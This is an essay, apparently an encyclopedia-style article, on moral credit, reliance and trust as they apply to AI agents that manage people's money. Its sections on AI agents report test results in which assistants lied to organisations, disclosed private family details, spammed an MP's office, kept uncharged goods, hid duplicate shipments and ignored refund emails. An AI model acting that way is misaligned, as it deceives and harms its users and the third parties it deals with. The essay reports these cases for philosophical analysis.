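# Praiseworthiness and Warranted Trust in AI Systems

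## What do moral credit, reliance and trust mean?

People judge one another praiseworthy or trustworthy largely by how they behave. A person is praiseworthy, or deserves moral credit, when a right action reflects well on them. A person is trustworthy when it is fitting for others to trust them, usually with a particular task. Philosophers developed their accounts of both with humans in mind, and mostly in separate literatures. AI systems that act on people's behalf raise questions of praise and trust together, because such a system may repeatedly do the right thing while nobody can say with confidence why.

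Suppose an elderly woman uses an AI agent to pay her bills. The agent is a program that can read her post and bank statements, send messages and move her money. Her electricity supplier owes her a refund of £30 but sends £300, and neither she nor the supplier notices. The agent compares the payment with the final bill, reports the error to the supplier, and tells the woman that £270 of her balance is not hers to spend.

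Three different agents could have sent that message. A rule-following agent has a fixed instruction from its developer to report any refund larger than the sum due, and nothing else about the situation affects what it does. A claim-weighing agent has no such instruction. It reports the error because the money belongs to the supplier, and it gives weight to that kind of fact in its decisions generally, so it would also speak up if a shop delivered a second heater by mistake. A reward-trained agent has learned that reporting earns a reward. It reports errors when it sees signs that doing so will be rewarded, and the supplier's loss affects its conduct only as one of those signs.

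Sending the report is equally right whichever agent does it, but it is much less clear that the agents deserve equal credit. The rule-following agent seems a poor candidate for credit, which might go instead to the developer, who saw that suppliers have a claim to their own money. The reward-trained agent resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The claim-weighing agent comes closest to what people admire in an honest human bookkeeper, though a sceptic would say that no program can deserve credit for anything.

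The agents rank differently on whether the woman can rely on them to handle her money. The rule-following agent is predictable, but its rule covers refunds and gives no guidance when a stranger's wages land in her account. The reward-trained agent may be just as steady as long as honesty seems to be rewarded, but it is hard to know what it would do if no one could find out. The claim-weighing agent is vulnerable to fraud, although it sounds the safest. Fraudsters sometimes write to people pretending to have refunded them too much and ask for the difference back. If the agent is bad at telling suppliers' real claims from false ones, it could send the woman's savings to a thief. The rule-following agent would avoid this because it compares the payment on the bank statement with the bill.

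### Moral credit and the reasons behind an action

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. (In ethics an "agent" is anyone who acts; the word has a narrower sense in computing.) She distinguishes this from the action's moral desirability, which concerns whether it was right and how good or bad it was to do. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the givers do not deserve the same praise. An action can therefore be right without having positive moral worth, which requires that the agent deserve credit for it.

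An action's right-making reasons are the facts that make it right. In the woman's case, the main one is that the £270 belongs to the supplier. Arpaly holds that an agent is praiseworthy for doing the right thing when she does it for its right-making reasons. Fearnley calls this view the Right Reasons Thesis and describes it as a popular approach.

Acting for a reason on one occasion draws on reasons-responsiveness, the more general capacity to recognise relevant reasons and to act differently when they differ. One can test for it by changing the facts. If the supplier writes to say that it has spotted the mistake and would like the woman to keep the money as an apology for a bad winter, the reason for returning it is gone. A responsive agent then lets the matter drop, whereas the rule-following agent still finds a mismatch and files its report. If the supplier instead still has its claim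 to the money, but its records are so chaotic that no one would ever trace the payment, the change has no moral weight, and a responsive agent still reports the error.

Robustness is the degree to which good behaviour persists when circumstances change, including in unfamiliar cases. It is easy to confuse with responsiveness to reasons because the two are tested in much the same way, but robustness describes the conduct, whatever produces it. A fixed rule might handle ten thousand refunds in a row correctly, across every supplier in the country, without responding to the reasons that make those decisions right. Some philosophers also speak of the robustness of a motive. Fearnley proposes to measure how robust a praiseworthy motive is by asking what would have moved the agent if circumstances had been different. A robust motive does not guarantee robust conduct, since someone who would mean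 well in any circumstances may still make mistakes in most of them.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People rely on many things that they do not trust in any rich sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of a chair that one expects to hold and weather that one expects not to turn suddenly cold. To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. This is close to the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses to show that reliance does not require certainty. A woman relies on an agent to pay her bills once she stops opening them and budgets as though they had been paid, even if she has a few doubts.

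Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is. Annette Baier proposed goodwill, meaning concern for the truster or for what the truster cares about. She observed that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Other philosophers appeal to the trusted party's commitments, or to what the truster is entitled to expect.

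We usually trust someone to do a particular thing. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia, one might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Whether the woman can trust her agent is therefore several questions, because she needs it to pay on time, keep her affairs private and deal honestly in her name. An agent can do some of these things and fail at others. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six AI assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day period for claims had closed. The testers intercepted every outgoing message and had simulated recipients answer. One assistant, Fable 5.1, told five organisations about a mother's illness, a private family matter, and falsely claimed that the illness explained the late request. Another, Grok 4.7, sent 187 messages in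 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Neither could easily be faulted for lack of effort, but a user who had trusted them to pursue the claim would have been wrong to assume that they would also be honest and discreet.

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Either can exist without the other. People may trust a confidence trickster who is not trustworthy, or a suspicious village may distrust an honest stranger who is. Trustworthiness requires at least that the trusted party be competent at the task and willing to do it. One of the main disputes in the field is whether that willingness must also be of a certain kind or come from a certain motive.

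People can trust something that isn't trustworthy, so the Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways trust can be right. Trust is justified when it is rational for the truster, for instance because she has good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. Suppose the bill-paying agent has kept faultless accounts for two years, and the woman's son has checked a sample of them every month, but last week a software update made it careless with other people's money. Her trust is still justified but no longer well-grounded. Her neighbour signed up for the same product a year ago because she liked its voice. Until the update, the neighbour's trust was well-grounded by luck, but she had no justification for it. People call trust "warranted" in both senses, so a claim that an AI system warrants trust is incomplete until one knows which sense the speaker means. Only well-grounded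 trust removes the danger of being let down, but a truster has only her evidence to go on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia allows for a third sense, in which trust is warranted only if it is plausible, meaning that the conditions it requires exist. Whether they exist is rarely in doubt for people, but may be the first question to settle for machines. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher Karen Jones wrote that one can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She allows for artificial agents there, but does not explain how to recognise one.

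### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. Its developers first adjust those numbers until the model predicts an enormous body of existing writing well. They then train it on examples of the conduct they want and score its attempts at tasks, adjusting the numbers each round to make high-scoring conduct more likely. Written instructions at the time of use steer it further. Because the scores are given to what the model produces, a high score for reporting an overpayment can strengthen either a tendency to give weight to the supplier's claim or a tendency to look for signs that reporting will score well, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. So the claim-weighing agent and the reward-trained agent could both have come out of training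 by reward, and they differ in what their conduct now depends on.

An AI agent is such a model connected to tools. It works on a task over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested one by having it run a small vending business in its office. In *Project Vend*, Willison reproduces part of the agent's instructions, which told it that it owned a vending machine and should generate profits from it. He also lists its tools, including a notebook, web search and a way to message customers. The woman's agent is the same kind of system, with a letterbox and a bank account in place of the vending machine. Calling these programs agents is a computing convention, and it leaves open whether they are agents in the sense that matters for praise.

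Some evidence already shows what current models do when a supplier makes a mistake in their favour. Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the office shop, also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of the same business in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods that no one had charged it for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar conduct towards customers by an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, which reasoned in one run that ignoring emails about refunds would save money, as there was no clear penalty. The reward-trained agent would behave in roughly the same way once honesty was no longer rewarded.

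Money is the only score in these simulations, and a model told to look after someone's household accounts might well act differently. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied by Andon Labs' account, earned the most, an average of $15,515 against $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. A supplier could reasonably have relied on Astra. However, its truthful emails do not show whether it gave any weight to the suppliers' interests, so they do not settle whether it deserves moral credit. They are also a poor guide to how related models behave, since GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

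### The central question

AI can now pay people's bills, move their money and make financial decisions for them, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026). CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* reports that large American banks have found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts, in many cases because the customer gave the agent a username and password. In October 2026, several of those banks responded by letting outside agents see an account but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This restriction reduces what a customer stands to lose. It also leaves less room for trust, because trusting someone involves leaving them some discretion, and a person who monitors and constrains someone past a certain point is no longer trusting them.

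But delegation is useful mostly because the agent can use discretion. The woman wants an agent she does not have to watch, and sooner or later it will meet a case that neither she nor its developer foresaw. The supplier also depends on the agent's honesty, though it never chose the agent. That honesty cost the woman £270 that she might have liked to keep, and an agent devoted only to her interests might have said nothing.

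It seems that she would do better with an agent that responds to moral reasons, and the central question is why. Responsiveness to moral reasons may matter for trust only because it makes good behaviour more robust, so that the claim-weighing agent is worth having for cases that the rule omits and the rewards don't cover. Its reasons would then be evidence of how it will behave, and if she already had complete evidence of that, she would need to know nothing more. Or responsiveness may matter for some further reason, in which case she could have all that evidence, along with a perfect record, and still be right to think that something was missing. The answer affects what developers should try to build and what a buyer or regulator should ask to see. Both possibilities assume that responsiveness to moral reasons makes conduct more robust, and the fraudster's letter is one reason to doubt that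 it always will.

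## What makes a right action deserve moral credit?

Kant's shopkeeper does the right thing by charging fair prices, but Kant thought he earns no moral credit for it because he does it for the sake of business. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant explains that if an action conforms to the moral law but is not done for the law's sake, its conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", since a motive that is not moral will produce right actions now and then and wrong ones often. Isserow (2019) takes this passage as her starting point in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*.

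There are two objections to the profit motive. One is that it is unreliable, because honesty may stop being profitable. The other is that profit has nothing to do with why fair prices are right, which is presumably that customers have a claim not to be cheated. A motive open to one objection is usually open to the other, but not always, and much of the modern debate about moral worth concerns which of them explains why the shopkeeper earns no credit.

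Nearly everyone in the debate over moral credit accepts that a praiseworthy action can't be right merely by luck, a requirement called non-accidentality. In Isserow's examples, a person who happens to be standing under a balcony and breaks someone's fall deserves no praise, and neither does a man who deliberately rescues someone only because they owe him money. Even in the second case, it is an accident that the man's wish to recover a debt led him to do what was right.

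### Two accounts of the right motive

Philosophers who follow Kant hold that a right action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of concern to do what is right. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, calls this the Rightness Itself View. Barbara Herman defends it by arguing that a person with this motive has an interest in her action being right, so its rightness is no accident. In later versions of the view, Paulina Sliwa adds that the agent must know that the action is right and act on that knowledge, and Zoë Johnson King adds that the agent must do the right thing deliberately, which rules out doing it by accident.

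Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the rival account, the Right Reasons Thesis, which holds that an action has moral worth if and only if it is done for the reasons that make it right. Suppose someone carries a child out of a burning house. The Kantians hold that she deserves credit if she does it because it is right, while Arpaly and Markovits hold that she deserves credit if she does it because the child needs help, whether or not she thinks about right and wrong.

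The second account needs a qualification, because someone with a selfish goal can also act on the fact that makes an action right. Howard, in *The Goals of Moral Worth*, imagines an egoist who gets a pleasant tingle from helping people. She gives to a charity because the gift will help the needy, which is what makes giving right, but all she wants is the tingle. Defenders of this account usually reply that the agent must care about the right-making fact for its own sake. Howard instead makes the goal part of the reason, so that an egoist and an altruist who act on the same fact act for different reasons. On either view, the egoist earns no moral credit, and neither would the reward-trained agent that reports a refund error, even if machines can earn credit.

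Arpaly adds that the stronger the moral concern behind an action, the more praise its agent deserves. One of her characters keeps helping people while severely depressed. Another gives money on a Sunday morning because a charity has phoned and her credit card is close to the bed. Both act for moral reasons, but the second cares so little that her gift is due more to the phone call than to her moral concern.

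### Ron, Huckleberry Finn and Jean

Arpaly uses two characters to argue that concern for rightness is neither sufficient nor necessary for credit. The first, Ron, is an extremist who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He wants very much to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His concern is sincere and his action is right, yet he seems to deserve no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

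Sliwa can reply that Ron correctly believes he ought to spare Tamara, but derives this belief from a false and repugnant principle, which is a poor way to gain knowledge. So Ron is a counterexample to the simple Kantian view but probably not to Sliwa's.

Huckleberry Finn is harder for Kantians to accommodate. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he has grown up believing that this is stealing. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and may as well stay bad.

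Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that, if so, he did something good by accident. But she prefers a reading in which Huck's time with Jim on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts this into words. She points to the scene where Huck surprises himself by apologising to Jim, since nobody in his society would apologise to a man they thought subhuman. If Huck can't betray Jim because Jim is a person, then he acts on the same fact that makes it right to help.

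Sliwa and Johnson King deny that Huck, so described, deserves any credit. Singh agrees that he would deserve none if that description were right, but proposes instead that Huck tacitly treats Jim's personhood as a moral reason while telling himself the opposite. Otherwise, Singh argues, it is a mystery why Jim's personhood moves Huck at all. This preserves the common judgement that Huck is praiseworthy. But it leaves little difference between Singh's view and Arpaly's, because it is hard to say how tacitly treating someone's personhood as a moral reason differs from simply caring about him as a person.

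Singh tries to illustrate the difference with a surgeon called Jack, who saves a stranger from a snakebite. Jack is interested in saving lives for its own sake, as another man might be interested in draining venom from wounds, and he sees nothing morally significant in it. Singh thinks neither man deserves credit for doing right, but admits that readers react to them differently. Readers may be right to do so, because someone who wants strangers to live, for no further reason, already has much of what people admire in a rescuer.

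Sliwa offers a counterexample to the view that people deserve credit whenever they act for the reason that makes their action right. Jean gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to spare the friend a great embarrassment, and we can suppose that this is what makes it right. But nothing in Jean's motive would have ruled out killing the friend's ex-boyfriend if that had been the only way to spare her friend embarrassment. Sliwa concludes that Jean was lucky to do right and earns no credit. Herman had made a similar objection that people who act from a simple desire to help might help an art thief carry a painting as readily as they would help the artist.

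Isserow replies that hardly anyone's kindness is so undiscriminating. A woman who would gladly help a friend set up a computer need not be willing to help her set off a nuclear bomb. The complaint must be that Jean's motive doesn't guarantee that she would refuse to help with such things. But Thomas Hurka points out that a desire to do what is right doesn't guarantee this either, because someone who has it may help the thief in the mistaken belief that helping people matters more than property. A Kantian can secure the guarantee only by adding something like Sliwa's knowledge condition. The two sides then disagree about how reliably a motive must lead to right action, as well as about which motive earns credit.

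### Reliability without credit

Arpaly argues that no amount of reliability would make the shopkeeper praiseworthy. She imagines him in a world where some invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. He never cheats anyone there, and his honesty is secure, but it still seems accidental that he acts well. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the love of scandal and so reads a very good novel. Even if scandalous novels were always good, so that this reader chose well every time, the choices would show no literary judgement.

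Singh makes the same argument against Kant's words "contingent" and "precarious", which suggest that the trouble with the shopkeeper's honesty is a lack of robustness. Singh says his honesty could be extremely robust and still earn him no credit, because his motive would still have no suitable connection to the rightness of what he does. Even a kind motive may lack that connection. In Singh's example, Dora goes to a concert because she has misleading evidence that the proceeds will go to charity. Going is actually right because of a promise she made to a friend, which she has forgotten. Her motive reflects well on her, but she deserves no credit for keeping the promise.

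The comparison with *Lolita* helps to answer the worry that intuitions about Arpaly's world are unreliable. People have met plenty of shopkeepers who would cheat if it paid, so they may keep distrusting this one even though the story rules out cheating. But the verdict on the scandal-lover is the same, and nobody is afraid of what the scandal-lover will do next.

### Credit without reliability

Markovits argues that reliability isn't necessary for credit either. Her example is a fanatical dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have left them to save her dog if it had been in danger at the same time. Leaving them would presumably have been wrong, but it seems unfair to hold that against the rescue she did carry out. Herman and Markovits both distinguish the moral worth of a single action from the agent's overall virtue, and the dog-lover's priorities seem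 to be a matter of virtue.

Isserow sums this up as two constraints on any theory of moral worth. One is non-accidentality, and the other, which she calls pertinence, is that only the motives that actually led the agent to act bear on whether she deserves credit. Each is plausible alone, but they conflict. It is natural to show that Jean was not just lucky by asking what she would have done had things been different, and pertinence rules that question out. Anyone who still asks it will end up giving Jean less credit because of the ex-boyfriend and the dog-lover less credit because of the dog.

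Sliwa's knowledge condition appears to satisfy both constraints, because the agent has the knowledge in the actual case. Isserow thinks the condition still makes credit depend on other possible cases, since a person who knows that an action is right could not easily have been wrong about it. She also thinks it is too demanding. In her example, John sees a child drowning and is unsure whether saving her would violate some duty he has to himself. He is slightly more confident, with justification, that he ought to save her, and he jumps in. He doesn't know that he is doing right, so on Sliwa's account he earns no credit for the rescue, which seems harsh. Isserow wants a theory to allow credit for John, for children, who seldom have much moral insight, and for bad people who are starting to become decent.

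Her solution begins with a dog owner who has just pulled a pet poodle out of dangerous rapids. The owner might not have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane, but that is no reason to withhold praise. It does seem to matter if the owner would not have jumped in without anyone watching. Both points concern what the owner would have done in other circumstances, yet only the second seems to affect whether praise is due, so such facts can't be important in themselves. The second is important because it suggests that the owner's actual motive was to win applause.

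On Isserow's account, then, a right action is non-accidental in the relevant sense if the agent meets two conditions. She must care about the action's rightness, or about the features that make it right, for their own sake. She must also act competently, which requires justified beliefs about what she is doing but no special expertise. Cara fails the competence condition because she wants to do her duty but has no idea whether she ought to give to famine relief, and so tosses a coin. John meets this condition, and Jean can too if she is justified in believing that she ought to help her friend.

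Ron may be a problem for this proposal. He cares about doing right, and Isserow holds that whether a belief is justified depends on how things stand from the agent's own perspective, so a reliable connection to the truth is not enough. An extremist who had heard only extremist teaching might have grounds for sparing Tamara that seem excellent to him. To deny him credit, Isserow would have to hold that such teaching cannot justify a moral belief, however convincing it seems to the person who receives it.

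Her treatment of the two bystanders is still persuasive. If it is correct, an agent's robustness is evidence of what earns her credit but does not itself earn credit. For trust, one might expect the reverse, with a person's motives mattering only as evidence of how robustly she will behave.

### Two attempts to bring reliability back

Fearnley (2022), in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, thinks robustness deserves a larger place. She keeps the Right Reasons Thesis and adds a threshold: an agent is praiseworthy only if she does the right thing for the right-making reasons and would also do so in a range of other circumstances. Beyond the threshold, she deserves more credit the more of those circumstances she would act well in. Arpaly's shopkeeper still deserves no credit, because he never acts for the right reasons.

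The best argument for the threshold comes from mixed motives. Fearnley describes a politician who volunteers at a food bank because she wants to relieve suffering and because it will help her career. Either motive would have been enough. Now suppose the newspapers plan to call her a hypocrite because her own welfare reforms sent people to the food bank, and that she would stay at home if she knew. Then both motives only happened to favor volunteering that day, and without that coincidence she might not have done the right thing. The original thesis appears to give her credit regardless, because one of her motives was good. Denying credit to everyone with a second motive would be too harsh, since it would count against a man who helps a friend move house because he promised and because he enjoys helping. Fearnley's threshold offers a way to distinguish him from the politician.

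She also uses it to settle how much credit people deserve. Kirke and Lola each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF, Lola at once and Kirke after hours of pacing. Suppose, artificially, that Kirke's desire to help has a strength of 50 and the competing desire to keep the money has a strength of 49, while Lola's desire to help has a strength of 40 and nothing opposes it. In later work, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder measured credit by the strength of the good desire that an action manifests, and by that measure Kirke deserves more. Fearnley objects that this penalises Lola for not being tempted. She would ask instead whether each of them would still have given the money when hungry, irritable or unable to remember a banking password.

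To deal with the dog-lover case, Fearnley counts only normal circumstances, meaning those that fit both how things usually go and how they are supposed to go. Aisha runs a marathon for charity and would have dropped out if she had broken her ankle at the start. Since runners don't normally break their ankles at the start, this doesn't reduce her credit. Dogs and groups of strangers also rarely need heroic rescues at the same moment, so the dog-lover keeps her credit. Politicians, however, often get bad press, so the volunteer loses her credit if she would usually have given in to it.

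Fearnley concedes that she cannot say exactly how many circumstances are enough. More seriously, restricting the test to normal circumstances seems to let luck back in. Arpaly observes that a person may be a fair-weather friend for many years in a comfortable climate. If comfort is normal where he lives, he passes Fearnley's test, while someone with an equally shallow concern for his friends fails it in a country at war. However, Fearnley says that facts about other circumstances only measure the robustness of a motive and do not themselves confer moral worth. So she and Isserow are closer than they first appear, but they differ over whether the robustness of a good motive is part of what makes an action praiseworthy.

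In *Moral Worth and Consciousness*, Robison makes reliability part of the definition of moral worth. On his Value-Secured Reliability Theory, an action has moral worth to the extent that the agent's "value-secured reliable tie to the right" explains it. An agent has this tie when she reliably acts rightly in situations of that kind because her own values shape what she notices and how she responds to it. She would deserve no credit if her reliability came from another source, such as a benevolent power that arranged her surroundings so that she always did the right thing.

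Robison argues for the reliability requirement with the case of Soprano, who has promised Baritone to kill Tenor. Soprano knows that killing is wrong and that Tenor has been loyal to him, and he spares Tenor, but he would have killed him without hesitation if Tenor had been disloyal. Robison concludes that sparing him has no moral worth. The dog-lover would also have done something terrible had one fact been different, yet the natural verdict on her is the opposite. Isserow's approach can explain the difference without appealing to reliability. Soprano's readiness to kill a disloyal man suggests that he cared very little about Tenor's life even as he spared it. The dog-lover clearly did care about the strangers, though she cared about her dog more.

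The shopkeeper is an awkward case for Robison because the value he himself places on profit makes him reliable. Robison rejects the reply that the shopkeeper is not reliable enough because he might treat people badly outside business, since a professor can deserve credit for what he does in his department and still be callous to his family. Instead, Robison argues that when the shopkeeper gives an eight-year-old the correct change, his steady pursuit of profit explains the act better than any tie to the right does. That seems correct, but it means that the shopkeeper differs from an honest trader in what he cares about, as Arpaly held, and not in his reliability.

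### Habits and rules of thumb

People often act rightly without weighing reasons. They act from habit, or they follow a heuristic, a rule of thumb that relies on one or two features of a situation and ignores the rest. Whether someone who follows such a rule deserves credit is a separate question from how well the rule works in unfamiliar cases.

Arpaly holds that a habit doesn't deserve credit merely for being steady. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His record reflects well on him if it comes from devotion to his students, but not particularly if it comes from a blind work ethic that he would have shown just as faithfully as a manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Similarly, a well-drilled soldier may defend his city as dependably as a brave one without showing courage. Conversely, a teacher who was indifferent until a few months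 ago but now cares deeply can be as praiseworthy as the devoted Steve, since a long record is only an imperfect test of how deep someone's concern goes.

An automatic action can also have moral worth. Robison describes Roscoe, a fine listener who pauses at the right moments in difficult conversations without knowing that he does it. He notices a furrowed brow or a change of tone because he cares that people feel heard, and this leads him to pause. Robison accepts that acting from habit can have moral worth if the habit reliably leads to right action in the situation and the person's values do enough to explain what he notices and how he responds. Isserow's requirement of justified beliefs seems harder for Roscoe to meet, though she accepts that the justification can come from compassion, without reflection.

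Rules of thumb are more contested because they leave out things that matter morally. Singh imagines Anna, who must choose between telling a friend a hard truth and sparing the friend's feelings with a lie. Anna cares deeply about the truth and not at all about the feelings, so she tells the truth without deliberating. She satisfies the Right Reasons Thesis because she makes the right choice for the reason that makes it right. Singh still gives her no credit, because she had no interest in which choice the moral reasons favoured on balance. In his view, an agent deserves credit only if she acts on moral reasons because she takes them to be strong enough to make the action right. She may overlook weak considerations, but a rule that always ignores something as important as a friend's pain fails his test even when it gives the right answer.

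Cunningham, in *Moral Worth & Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*, instead traces the fault to a lack of know-how. Lucy has promised to do the school run, which clashes with a minor meeting. She has been in this situation before, so she does the school run without deliberating, because she promised. Had she thought it through, she would have reasoned that even minor meetings generally come before promises to family, but that she may ignore this when keeping the promise would also make her happy. Her quick decision draws on that muddled understanding, and Cunningham denies that she deserves any credit for it. She doesn't know how to respond to a promise as the kind of reason it is. A parent who did know how could act just as fast, on the same single thought, and be praiseworthy.

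Cunningham's diagnosis suits rules of thumb better than Singh's does, because people who act well under pressure often have no time to weigh anything. It suggests asking whether someone who follows a rule would recognise an exception, such as when keeping a promise would mean leaving an injured neighbour without help. On Isserow's view, the answer could only be evidence of what motivates the person now, but on Robison's, and in normal circumstances on Fearnley's, it would directly affect how much credit they deserve.

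A person may also deserve credit for choosing a rule, even when an action that follows from it deserves none. Sliwa's Peter gives part of his income to a charity that experts recommend, and the charity turns out to make a famine worse. He deserves no praise for supporting that charity, but Sliwa thinks he can deserve it for giving up the money and for taking expert advice. Cara also follows a rule when she uses her coin to decide what to do, but she deserves no credit for following it because she had no reason to think it would lead her to do right.

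## What does trusting a person add to relying on them?

Kant's shopkeeper earns no moral credit for charging fair prices, but whether his customers should trust him is a separate question. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) considers shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may keep going there because they have nowhere else to buy food. They rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions. If they also count on him to want his customers to come to no harm, they trust him. People often rely on and trust the same person, but they can keep relying on him after they stop trusting him.

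One could doubt that trust adds anything to reliance. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a subjective probability that someone will do something that benefits us or at least does us no harm, high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* (2012), objects that this counts people as trustworthy whatever gets them to do the job, whether fear, vanity, habit or kindness. Such people have nothing in common except that they will probably do it, so calling them trustworthy explains nothing and doesn't suggest how to make others more like them. Gambetta could answer that he only meant to describe confidence in an outcome. But most philosophers want an account of trust to explain why people react so differently when the person who fails them is someone they trusted rather than merely relied on, and his definition doesn't.

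### Goodwill and discretion

Baier argues that someone who trusts another person relies on that person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours relied only on his regular habits when they used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier also distinguishes trust from relying on someone's fear, anger or any other motive compatible with ill will. A blackmailer relies on his victim's fear, and a comedian on his audience's reactions, without trusting them. As a first approximation, she describes trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not expecting them to.

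This explains why betrayal is a fitting response to some failures and mere disappointment to others. But trust can fail without betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions parents who lend their teenagers the car, half expecting them to abuse the privilege, in the hope that being given responsibility will make them responsible. If the car comes back dented, the parents will probably only be disappointed. Matthew Bennett's *Demoralising Trust* describes a more painful case. Andrea and Ben have been close friends since childhood, but while she spends a year abroad, his tastes and interests change. He is honest and kind about his change of heart and tries to keep the friendship going, but it fades anyway. Andrea had trusted him to go on being her friend. Her loss is as serious as those many betrayals cause, but she has no complaint to make against him.

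The other half of Baier's account concerns what people hand over when they trust. Nobody can look after everything they care about alone, so people must let others get close enough to help, which is also close enough to do harm. Baier therefore models trust on entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values, such as her health, her children or her peace and quiet, in another's care. The trusted person has some discretion over how to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter needs a little, because if the postboxes are sealed, as they are in Washington on Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home and not leave it on a ledge. This discretion has limits, and a babysitter who repaints the nursery has exceeded them.

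Sticking rigidly to an agreement can also be a failure of trustworthiness. Baier imagines someone who promises to help her move house and arrives saying that he left his suddenly ill mother to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. She would accept no more promises from him. He did what he said he would do, but he showed that he can't judge when a promise should give way. Yet giving people discretion makes their negligence or ill will harder to detect. If a surgeon or a plumber does a bad job, the patient or customer may be unable to tell whether it was an honest mistake, and may go on trusting someone who means her harm.

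Trust also helps conspirators and exploiters, so Baier asks when a trusting relationship is morally decent. Her test is whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. Her example is an old-fashioned husband who leaves the care of the children to his wife. If he counts on her fear of poverty and of losing the children to keep her dutiful, she has a reason to look for ways around him once she realises this. If she does as she likes and counts on his not noticing, he will start to notice once he learns of it. But when someone acts from love, a shared concern for the children or pride in doing a job well, knowing that the other relies on these motives tends to strengthen them. If the husband concludes that only fear keeps his wife at her duties, Baier thinks he has stopped trusting her altogether and would be wise to leave her no discretion.

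Baier had several doubts about this test. It assumes that people resent being controlled through fear or ignorance, so horrifying relationships could pass it if some people do not. In a few settings, such as the public's trust that others will refrain from open crime, some fear of punishment is proper and everyone knows about it. The test also considers two people at a time, ignoring the other relationships that affect theirs, and it hardly applies to brief encounters with strangers. Even sound trust might not survive being tested, because trust is "a fragile plant" that may not endure an inspection of its roots. Baier suggests leaving it unexamined until there is already some distrust, which she admits is a gamble on the justice of the society one happens to live in.

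Many critics accept that trust involves discretion and vulnerability but deny that it requires goodwill. Onora O'Neill and others argue that we trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well. Baier can reply that the goodwill may be minimal. A reader alone in the library stacks trusts the other readers only with her safety and peace for the next hour, which requires only ordinary decency from them. Richard Holton's confidence trickster is a harder case, because he relies on his victim's goodwill when he asks for money but doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley responds that people who trust someone believe that person owes them goodwill, and the trickster doesn't believe this about his victim. Baier's idea of entrusting may also help, since the trickster has left nothing of his own in his victim's care.

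### Being counted on

Jones first tried to repair Baier's theory. In a 1996 paper she described trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some area of life, together with the expectation that this person will be favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome. If an acquaintance starts treating you as a confidant, you may well object to his counting on you, even though you can hardly object to his thinking that you are kind. Jones also thought that trust is partly an emotional attitude that affects how we interpret what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that it "restricts the inferences we will make" about how someone is likely to act. A trusting person whose friend is late will think of traffic before disrespect, and this tendency makes her easier to fool.

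By 2012 Jones had dropped goodwill from her account because she could not define it satisfactorily. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it excludes too many people, such as a doctor who is scrupulous with patients she doesn't especially like. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness, benevolence and integrity, it means only that some positive motive is present, and that motive may not be directed at the person who trusts. Requiring instead that a trustworthy person lack ill will doesn't help much, because, as Jones observes, she can snarl at the whole world on a bad morning and still come through for the people who are counting on her.

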